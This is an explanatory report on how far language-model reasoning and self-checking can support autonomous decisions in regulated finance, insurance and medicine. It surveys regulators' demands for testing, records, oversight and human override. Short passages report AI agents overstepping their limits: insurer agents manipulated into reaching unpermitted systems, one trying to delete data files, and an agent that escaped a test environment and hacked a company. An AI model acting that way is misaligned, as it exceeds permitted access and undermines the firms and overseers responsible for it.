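# Reasoning and self-verification in language models as conditions for autonomous decisions in regulated industries

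## What is an autonomous decision, and what would a model have to do to make one?

An autonomous decision is one that takes effect without a person first approving that particular case. Computers have made such decisions for decades. A card network, for example, can decline a payment in under a second without an employee looking at it. These older systems apply fixed rules or turn a fixed set of inputs into a score. Banks, insurers and health services are now starting to hand some of this work to language models, which can read a doctor's letter or a policy document and then carry out a series of actions. Before an organisation leaves a decision to such a system, it needs to know how well the system plans those actions, how well it finds its own errors, and how good the evidence for both is.

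### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it instead of writing rules for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual method, deep learning, in which the program processes a very large number of examples and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. An auditor can read the line in a conventional claims program that handles exclusions, but a language model has no such line, so an insurer learns how well it handles exclusions mostly by giving it cases and checking the answers.

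A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Writing the trace takes extra computing power each time someone uses the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports particular gains from this technique in mathematics, coding and science.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent", even among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", stresses the result. Anthropic's, "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", stresses the model's control of the process (an LLM is a large language model). Here an agent is a language model that acts through software tools, sees the results and chooses its next action. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a search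 of the policy database or a bank transfer. The model writes a request for a tool, the surrounding software runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The cycle repeats until the task ends. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents carry heightened risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. Someone who reads a wrong sentence can still ignore it, but a wrong transfer moves the money as soon as the software runs it.

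### What makes an industry regulated

Details differ by country, but a regulated industry is one where a firm or professional needs a licence to work, and an authority can take it away. The licence brings duties to customers. An insurer has to handle claims fairly, and a doctor owes patients a certain standard of care. Named people answer for failures, and inspectors can ask for the records behind a decision years later.

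A language model can't hold a licence, pay a fine or lose the right to practise. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that financial institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the monitoring. (The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, issued this text as a draft in June 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it published the final version, with twelve voluntary practices, in October.) In a bank or an insurer, a person is therefore answerable for every autonomous decision without having seen it.

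### From advice to action

Engineers graded machine autonomy long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has a well-known scale for self-driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each named after the role left to the user. In an insurer's claims department the user is the claims handler, and the levels would look roughly like this:

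| Level | Role of the handler | How a claim proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The handler works through the claim and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of a medical report |
| 2 | Collaborator | Handler and agent divide the work, and the handler can edit or take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the handler for expertise, such as how the firm reads an unclear clause |
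| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything, and the handler steps in only when it is stuck or an action needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles the claim, and the handler can only read the log or switch the agent off |

Autonomous decisions can begin at level 4, depending on which actions need sign-off. If every payment and refusal needs it, the agent makes no autonomous decisions, however much of the work it does. If only payments above $10,000 need it, the agent must get approval for those but decides smaller payments and all refusals autonomously. An insurer that thinks only about money going out could easily overlook the refusals.

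Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, narrow job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, meaning the capacity to act at all. Agency depends on an agent's tools, so an agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised and do little damage. An insurer can therefore limit agency by withholding the payment tool, or limit autonomy by supplying the tool and requiring approval for its use.

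Regulators have their own terms for the same range. *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person approves every decision before it takes effect. The Financial Stability Board suggests this arrangement where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving a health insurance claim. *Human-on-the-loop* means that the system acts alone and a person steps in periodically or when alerted. The Board's example is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries and alerts staff when software detects that a customer is frustrated. The draft also lists kill switches, which halt a system, and contestability, which lets a customer appeal. Both are compatible with autonomous decisions, since an appeal, for example, may reverse a refusal only after it has taken effect.

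### An invented example: a medical claim in twenty steps

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes claims management as verifying that a policy covers a loss, working out the amount, and paying or denying the claim. In the following hypothetical case, an insurer leaves all three steps to an agent.

A policyholder has a knee operation and sends in a bill for $9,200. The operation and hospital stay cost $8,000, physiotherapy $900 and a private room $300. Her policy excludes private rooms and caps physiotherapy at $600. From what is left the insurer subtracts a deductible of $500, the part she bears herself, and pays 80% of the rest. The policy also excludes conditions that existed before it began. The agent works in twenty steps:

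| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Documents | 1. log the claim; 2. read the claim form; 3. read the hospital's bill; 4. read the surgeon's report; 5. request anything missing |
| Eligibility | 6. match the patient to a policy; 7. confirm that the policy was in force on the day of treatment; 8. confirm that the claim arrived in time |
| Event and cause | 9. identify the diagnosis and treatment; 10. establish when and how the condition arose |
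| Cover and exclusions | 11. check that the policy covers the treatment; 12. apply the exclusions; 13. apply any exceptions to them; 14. ask whether another insurer has paid |
| Amount | 15. strike out uncovered items; 16. apply the caps; 17. subtract the deductible and take 80%; 18. check the sum |
| Outcome | 19. choose whether to pay, refuse or refer the claim to a person; 20. send the money or the refusal letter, and file a record |

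If no exclusion applies to the knee itself and no other insurer has paid, the right payment is (8,000 + 600 − 500) × 0.80 = $6,480.

The middle stages follow *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities that splits a claim decision into eligibility, event and causation, and coverage and exclusions, then asks whether to pay and how much. The test also changes selected facts in a claim file, holding the rest fixed, to check whether the right later judgments change with them. *InsClaimBench* found that correct individual judgments can still lead to a wrong payout, and that a payout can be correct despite a wrong judgment. Suppose the agent misdates the knee injury by six months, but the true and mistaken dates both fall after the policy began. The customer still gets $6,480, and nobody complains. For someone who bought a policy more recently, the same mistake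 could turn a payment into a refusal.

### Four abilities, and how each one fails

The first ability the agent needs is planning. A plan is an ordered sequence of actions meant to lead from the present state to a goal without breaking a rule. Suppose the agent sends the money (step 20) before it asks about other insurers (step 14). It pays $6,480 and then learns that an employer's scheme had already paid $3,000 of the bill. The agent performed each action properly but overpaid because the order was wrong. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes the same hazard in an agent that takes its instructions from a language model, where an error in the model's output could lead the agent to duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or act outside its permitted range.

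An agent with a sound plan can still make a mistake in carrying it out. At step 16, for example, it might look up the physiotherapy cap in last year's policy wording and find $400, when the current cap is $600. It would then calculate the payment as (8,000 + 400 − 500) × 0.80 = $6,320, which is $160 too little.

Step 18 is meant to catch this. But the agent may only redo the arithmetic, which is correct, without going back to the policy. The customer is then $160 short, and the file records a successful check. An agent can be good at avoiding errors but bad at noticing them, or the reverse.

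The last ability is knowing when to stop and ask. Suppose the surgeon's report mentions "knee pain for some years" and the policy is fourteen months old. If the old pain came from the condition the surgeon treated, the exclusion applies and the right payment is zero. If it came from something else, the right payment is still $6,480. The documents don't show which is true, so the agent should escalate the case to a person. If it assumes the first and refuses the claim, a search for errors may find nothing, because the agent may have read every page accurately and followed a good plan. On the zero-to-five scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), this ability marks level 3, where an agent acts alone in some conditions and decides for itself when to hand control back. Ordinary software can do part of this job, such as stopping every payment above $10,000, but recognising that a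 surgeon's remark leaves a claim undecided takes judgment from the model. Feng and colleagues list a closely related problem, how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval, among their open questions.

### Checking an answer

A verifier is whatever judges an answer, whether the same model, another model, a program or a person. In self-verification, a model judges whether its own answer or step is correct, while in an external check a different verifier does. If the insurer's software prompts the agent to check whether $6,320 is right, that is self-verification, even in a fresh session. If a small program fetches the current cap from the policy database and recalculates the payment, that is an external check. An external check isn't automatically better, since a program that recalculated from the agent's own figure of $400 would approve the wrong sum every time.

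Two numbers describe how well a verifier works. Its catch rate is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. (Both apply equally to single steps.) Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent settles 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A verifier flags 70 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones, so its catch rate is 70% and its false alarm rate 5%. People now have 115 claims to look at. The other 885 go out unreviewed, and 30 of them, or 3.4%, are wrong. In general, if *e* is the share of wrong answers before checking, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of wrong answers among those that pass is

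e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

Neither rate means much alone, because a verifier can catch every error by flagging everything, without saving any work, or avoid false alarms by approving everything. The usefulness of its flags also depends on how many claims are wrong. If the agent improves until only 10 claims in 1,000 are wrong, the same verifier flags 7 of those and about 50 correct ones, so nearly nine flags in ten are false alarms.

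### Validating a system

Validation is the work an organisation does to find out how a whole system behaves across many claims, whereas checking an answer concerns only one. It takes place before the organisation relies on the system and at intervals afterwards. In the Financial Stability Board's draft, firms test during development, preferably against thresholds they set before seeing any results. After launch, they repeat the tests on new data and assign staff to try to break the system. One large international bank postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business after testing showed that it did not consistently beat the older method and that the training data did not represent the data it would meet in use. Inspecting a single output would not have revealed either problem. DIGIT reports another case from the Board's final text, in which a large life insurer found during testing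 that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent attempted to delete data files.

Verification and validation depend on each other. An organisation can learn a verifier's catch rate only through validation, which means collecting a sample of answers, establishing independently which are wrong, and counting how many of those the verifier flagged. But good validation results do not show that any particular answer is right. If real claims resemble the test claims, an agent that settles 97% of the test claims correctly will get about 30 in every 1,000 real claims wrong, and the test result does not identify which. The results also apply only to the system tested, so an insurer has to measure again whenever it rewrites its policies or its supplier replaces the underlying model.

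## What do regulators and firms ask for before a model may decide alone?

Regulators mostly ask for evidence and controls outside the model: test results, records, limits on what the system can do, and people who can stop it or reverse its decisions. None of the main rules in finance, medicine, data protection or EU law on AI requires a language model to check its own answers.

### Why regulators want evidence first

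Some decisions are irreversible. If the agent in the knee claim pays too much, the insurer can ask for the money back. But suppose another policyholder needs the insurer's approval before surgery, and an agent wrongly refuses it. She may wait months for an appeal, and winning it won't repair a joint that has worsened while she waited. Better reasoning and self-checking make such a refusal less likely but don't make it easier to undo, so the insurer also has to change its process. It could hold each refusal for two days so that a person has time to stop it, or let the agent approve operations but never refuse them.

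An agent can also repeat the same error across many claims. A claims handler who misreads a clause gets her own claims wrong, but her colleagues may read it correctly. An insurer that runs one agent on every claim loses this variety. Suppose 10,000 claims a year depend on a single clause. If the agent makes unrelated slips on 1% of them, the insurer can expect about 100 wrong decisions a year, and roughly between 80 and 120 in 95 years out of 100. Now suppose the agent makes no such slips, but there is a 1% chance that it has misunderstood the clause and gets all 10,000 claims wrong. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 100, but the standard deviation rises from about 10 to about 995.

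Self-checking works better on scattered slips than on a misunderstood clause, because a model that misread the clause once may misread it again during the check. An independent reader who knows the clause would need only a handful of files to discover that every decision was wrong. Mills (2026) raises a similar concern about whole markets in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). If many firms rely on similar models, data and suppliers, they may all fail in the same way at the same time.

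The firm also stays liable, whichever model it uses. When a customer complains, the manager responsible for claims has to show what the agent read, which policy terms it applied and who allowed it to settle claims of that size. A more accurate agent will cause fewer complaints, but the insurer still has to build the system to record these facts. A note that the agent checked its own work is little help if the check repeated the mistake.

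Finally, customers need a way to contest a decision. The policyholder with "knee pain for some years" in her file might have a letter from an earlier doctor that links the pain to a different condition. The agent did not have the letter, so rereading the file would not have changed its answer. She needs someone who will consider the letter and has the authority to reverse the refusal.

### International guidance for finance

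The Financial Stability Board's practices are not binding, and its June 2026 draft describes them as a menu from which institutions choose according to their size and the risk of each use. According to the law firm Skadden's guide to the draft, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the practices are still likely to influence supervisors because they bring together what major regulators already expect.

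The draft's first controls limit what an agent can do. A firm gives each agent its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires. It defines actions that the agent must never take and others that need a person's approval, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope. For payments, the firm can also require human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, or keep the agent out of the payment system so that a person has to make each transfer. Under these controls, the agent handling the knee claim might be able to read the policy and calculate the $6,480 but not send the money.

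Firms also keep a record of the agent's work, which can include its reasoning at each point where it decided something alone, the tools and data it used, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success. Supervising staff look for signs that an agent is going beyond its task, such as searches of customer records that the task doesn't require. People who did not design the system should monitor it after launch.

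Human oversight must itself be effective under the draft, which means that the people involved have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A firm should therefore investigate if its staff approve every recommendation unchanged. (How well people catch a model's errors is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed.)

The draft does not make case-by-case approval the standard for every use. Besides human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, it lists *AI-in-the-loop*, in which AI helps people with monitoring, for example by sending automated alerts, and *human-in-command*, in which people set the limits of the agent's autonomy and manage its overall effects. The Board intends human-in-command for highly autonomous systems such as agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* links these recommendations to the limits of human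 review at scale. In May, before the draft appeared, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Board already considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

The final guidance of 15 October put more weight on human approval in risky cases. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should set "clear, risk-based triggers" for when an agent must seek it, with more intensive oversight for higher-risk uses. An insurer might choose triggers like these:

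- the payment exceeds $10,000;
- the agent proposes to refuse a claim because of an earlier illness;
- the customer is in hospital or has told the insurer about a disability;
- the next action needs a tool that the agent doesn't normally use.

Ordinary software can apply all four. None depends on the agent noticing that it may be wrong, so they still work when the agent is confidently mistaken. But they miss difficult cases that look routine, such as a $900 claim that the agent proposes to pay although the surgeon's letter is ambiguous.

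The Board also dropped its June suggestion to adapt personnel controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager who watches a new employee settle fifty claims well can reasonably assume that the employee understands the policy and will cope with a fifty-first claim that uses different words. That assumption is less safe with a language model because, as the June draft notes, small changes in wording can change the output significantly. A firm may therefore learn too little about an agent from a trial period designed for people.

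According to Reuters, the Board strengthened the advice because of comments on the draft, growing interest among firms and the distinct risks of agents. Recent incidents had also worried policymakers. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Taiwanese news report *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026), the final guidance adds a principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the powers and access that its task needs.

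### US bank guidance

From 2011, the main US text on this subject was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on model risk, which is the risk of loss from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, three bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is mainly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets.

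SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI because it considers them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical credit score but not an agent that reads an applicant's letters and decides on the loan, so the agent gets less specific guidance even though it is less predictable.

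Banks still face limits on how they use agents. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Other statutes apply whether a person or an agent makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires banks to investigate errors that customers report in electronic payments.

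A bank could still borrow the methods of SR 26-2 for its agents. Under these methods, the bank generally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its outputs with actual outcomes and keeps monitoring it as the bank's products and customers change. The same applies to models the bank buys, even when the supplier keeps the code and training data secret.

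SR 26-2 also keeps the best-known idea from SR 11-7, "effective challenge". This is critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to bring about changes. An agent that reviews its own answer isn't independent. A second model from another company might be more independent, and might even have the expertise, but it has no standing. It can flag a problem, but somebody else needs the authority to withdraw the first model.

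The trend in Washington is towards fewer demands on small banks. Randall (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted regulators to scale back oversight requirements for smaller institutions. British banks face firmer oversight. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's policy on model risk, as a live expectation "with enforcement bite".

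### The UK: existing duties for new systems

The FCA, which supervises how UK financial firms treat customers, has chosen not to write special rules for AI. Its board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI would affect retail finance by 2030 and beyond. After receiving 140 written submissions, Mills reported in July 2026 and concluded that the existing framework was sound. The main parts relevant here are the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm's business, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. No firm argued for changing the accountability model, though many were still working out how to comply with it as they automated more.

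Mills arranges AI uses on a scale with the same five role names as Feng and colleagues, from operator to observer, but defines the fourth role, approver, differently. AI can already make some decisions autonomously at this level on Feng and colleagues' scale. Mills's approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and the AI acts continuously within agreed limits only at the observer stage. A firm that reports "level 4" to its board therefore needs to say which scale it means.

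Mills expects few parts of financial services to become fully autonomous. He writes in his foreword that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well" with current regulation or with what British society wants. He gives no error rate at which this would change, but his report recommends that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its framework as needed. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA planned to review within three to six months which activities fall under its rules, leaving the Senior Managers Regime and Consumer Duty unchanged. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also favours outcomes-based regulation over new AI-specific regimes.

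When regulators set outcomes, firms can choose their methods but must work out what counts as proof. The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, a collection of good and poor practices drawn partly from its own testing schemes for firms. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the collection's main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to have evidence ready. Average accuracy would probably not be enough for an insurer that uses an AI agent to settle claims. If the agent settles 97% of all claims correctly but only 85% of those from customers with disabilities, the average hides a poor outcome for a group that the Consumer Duty is meant to protect.

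The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) a month later, a page of expectations for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulator's main concern is agents that don't just provide information but move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Their makers have to identify which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation. Some products may need it at launch, and others only after they gain new functions. Stan (2026) reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. When a regulated firm uses an agent, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning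 on agentic AI* (2026).

Authorisation also affects what customers can do after a mistake. In research for Mills, about 26% of UK adults trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realised they would have no formal route to compensation. One in five were open to AI making decisions for them, and demand was strongest in complex or high-stakes areas such as debt and pensions.

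### US rules for medical software

US device law treats software that helps a clinician decide very differently from software that decides alone. The dividing line comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
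2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition concerns whether the clinician can check the software. A program that gives no basis for its answers would not qualify, however well it verifies them itself, though a less accurate program might if it sets out its sources and logic. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relaxed its reading of the exemption. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. The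 clinician must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation.

Software that diagnoses or treats without a clinician's review falls outside the exemption. Its maker normally has to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective for a stated use, and the amount depends on the risk. The standard example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and indicates whether a primary-care clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist, without a doctor interpreting the photographs. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. It detected about 87% of patients with the disease and cleared about 90% of those without it, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% the investigators had set in advance. The trial compared the software's results with those of independent experts, but did not test whether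 the software could find its own errors.

IDx-DR also shows how narrow such permission is, since the FDA authorised it for only one disease in a defined group of patients. A language model that can discuss any symptom would be much harder to test in this way, because the number of possible cases has no clear limit. Its maker may also update it every few months. The FDA has a procedure for updates in which the maker specifies the changes and their tests in advance, but a maker that buys its underlying model from another company may not know what will change.

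Device law covers the product, while state law largely decides who may practise medicine. States can relax those rules, as Utah has done for a pilot of automated prescription renewals, or tighten them. Since 2025, California has required that only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional refuse, delay or change care for health insurers on grounds of medical necessity. An algorithm may assist but may not make these decisions, however accurate it is. The restriction reflects the difference between automatically approving too much care, which costs the insurer money, and wrongly refusing care, which harms the patient.

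### European law on AI and personal data

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that score people's creditworthiness or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, as well as the AI in many medical devices. The Act's list does not include settling insurance claims, so the agent in the knee example might not be covered, even though its refusals matter a great deal to customers.

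Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it, but they do not generally have to approve every case. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, the Act generally prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two people have separately verified it.

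Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their life. Their instructions must state how accurate they are. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. A developer could count a self-checking step towards this resilience, but the article doesn't require one. It also doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate for a credit decision.

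These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed both dates. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal set the latest dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

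The knee claim falls under a stricter rule because it relies on health data. An insurer may base a solely automated decision on such data only with the customer's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must protect the customer's rights in either case. Article 22 has no exception for accuracy, so these limits would apply even if the insurer proved that its agent makes fewer errors than its staff.

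Adding a person to the process doesn't always take a decision outside Article 22 either. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a bank employee who simply follows the score changes little. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since allowed solely automated decisions more widely, but it keeps tight limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records, and it keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

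### Do any of these texts require self-verification?

They do not. What they ask for falls under four headings, though not every text covers all of them:

| Text | Performance | Records | Independent judgment | Human authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board (voluntary) | Thresholds, preferably set before testing | The agent's key steps and its use of tools | Monitoring by staff who did not design the system | Approval of risky actions, and a way to halt the agent |
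| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 (voluntary, excludes agents) | Validation, generally before first use | A model inventory and documentation | Effective challenge | Experts with the standing to bring about changes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Appropriate and stated accuracy | Automatic logs | An outside body for many medical devices, but usually the developer itself for credit scoring | Power to override or stop |
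| GDPR, Article 22 | No standard | No specific duty | A person, when the customer asks for one | Power to change the decision |
| US device law, software that decides alone | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Records of design and quality control | The FDA | Depends on the authorised use |

Of these documents, the Financial Stability Board's draft comes closest to self-verification, in a passage on confidence scores. A model can attach such a score to its output, and the draft gives a low score as one example of when a person should step in. The score is the model's judgment of its own answer, but it is one option among several. The draft also allows AI to do the monitoring as firms run more systems. If a different model does the monitoring, the check is external, and the firm remains accountable for both models.

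Self-checking can still help a firm meet these demands, because validation measures the whole system, including the check. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the agent got 10% wrong, but only 3.4% of the claims that went out unreviewed after the check were wrong. If the agent did the checking itself and the insurer had set a limit of 4%, the system would meet the limit only with the check. The validator doesn't need to know how the check works, only how many wrong decisions get past it. To count them, the validator needs to establish the right answers independently, because if the agent judged its own decisions, the errors it failed to notice would count as correct.

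None of these texts sets a maximum error rate for language models. The Board leaves thresholds to each firm, and the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. This flexibility is sensible because wrongly blocked card payments and wrongly refused operations should have different limits. But two insurers could also deploy the same agent after very different tests and both argue that they had met the standard.

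### What firms add by choice

Much of what firms do is more than binding rules require. According to Mills, UK retail financial firms have mostly kept people in the loop so far, though they are now testing and introducing more autonomous uses. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a similar pattern at banks, which use AI widely for documents, fraud and internal controls but are more cautious about core financial decisions in customer-facing work. According to the draft, they are cautious because AI's outputs are hard to explain and the risk is higher.

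Agents are nevertheless common. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those had given them autonomy. That autonomy may not include making autonomous decisions as defined here. For example, an agent that collects documents overnight without supervision has some autonomy, even if a person decides the claim the next morning.

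Firms have the clearest case for giving a model more autonomy where people are too slow and mistakes are easy to reverse. 葉 describes an example from the Board's final report, in which a large international bank uses agents to monitor more than 80 million transaction signals a day. The system is responsible for 75% of the bank's rules against card fraud, and fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were over 20% lower than a year earlier. No team could read that many signals, and a bank can unblock a card within minutes. The figures do not show how much of the fall came from the agents. They also don't show how many honest customers had a payment declined, which a bank would need to know before extending the system's powers.

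Firms also want to remove people from routine work to cut costs. According to the same account, a large insurer used AI to avoid about 400,000 manual operations in 2025. The savings disappear if staff have to redo every case, so firms look for controls that cost less than full review.

Spending limits are among the cheapest safeguards. Suppose an insurer lets its agent pay up to $10,000 per claim without approval, and the agent settles 200 claims a day. If a fault or a fraudster made it pay the maximum every time, the insurer would lose $2 million before the next morning's review. A total daily limit of $300,000 would cap the loss at that amount. The limit holds however badly the model performs, provided that separate software enforces it and the agent can't change it. But it doesn't protect customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses. To protect them, the insurer could also limit the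 number of refusals per day or send every refusal to a person.

Firms can also give an agent more freedom in stages. The insurer might first run it alongside staff without letting it act, then let it pay small, simple claims, and raise the limit if the results stay good. This is slower than a single launch, but mistakes cost less while the insurer is still learning how often they occur. If tests give cause for concern, the draft recommends more intensive human oversight, or restricting the agent to lower-risk work until the problem is solved.

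Self-checking is one of these voluntary measures. An insurer has good reason to try it because it takes little computing time and is cheaper than paying a person to review the same claim. The insurer can then reduce its other controls, but only as far as the measured catch rate justifies.

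## Can language models plan and carry out a long sequence of actions?

The best models can now write valid plans of several hundred actions, whereas models from 2023 failed at plans of a dozen. They are less dependable at carrying out a plan through software tools that sometimes fail. A model may also complete a task once and fail it on the next attempt, which matters more to an insurer than how long a task it can complete.

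### What makes a plan valid

A planning problem starts from a state, the set of facts that hold at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it changes. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the goal holds after the last action.

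Part of the knee claim can be written this way. At the start, the claim form and the hospital's bill are on file. The goal is for the file to be complete and the money sent.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Match the policy | Claim form on file | Policy known |
| Read the bill | Bill on file | Charges known |
| Ask other insurers | Policy known | Other cover known |
| Calculate the payment | Policy, charges and other cover known | Amount known |
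| Send the money | Amount known | Money sent |
| Record the decision | Money sent | File complete |

A short program called a validator can test any plan against this table. It starts from the initial facts, checks the first action's preconditions, applies its effects and moves on to the next action. Suppose an agent proposes to match the policy, read the bill, calculate, send the money, ask other insurers and then record the decision. The validator accepts the first two actions and stops at the third, because asking other insurers has to come before calculating. The six actions have 720 possible orders, of which only three are valid.

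However, the validator checks the plan only against the table. If the person who wrote the table forgot to list other cover as a precondition for calculating the payment, the validator would accept the plan that overpays. A valid plan can also fail when it is carried out, for example if the other insurer never replies.

### From small puzzles to competition problems

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that planning programs and validators can read. Early language models could not reliably solve even the simple puzzles in PlanBench, a test from 2023, that involve restacking at most five blocks and have solutions of at most 16 moves. Some models solved none once researchers replaced the meaningful words with arbitrary ones, which suggested that the models relied on familiar text. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues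 stated the prevailing view in the title of a position paper, *LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-modulo frameworks*.

That view is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for specialised planning programs. These included restacking blocks, routing delivery vehicles, running a lift and coordinating planetary rovers. The researchers generated 45 new tasks of each kind, 360 in all, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The largest task had 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

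Each model received the formal description, two worked examples from other kinds of problem and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A validator called VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers gave three conventional planners 30 minutes per task. They also repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

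| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (conventional planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
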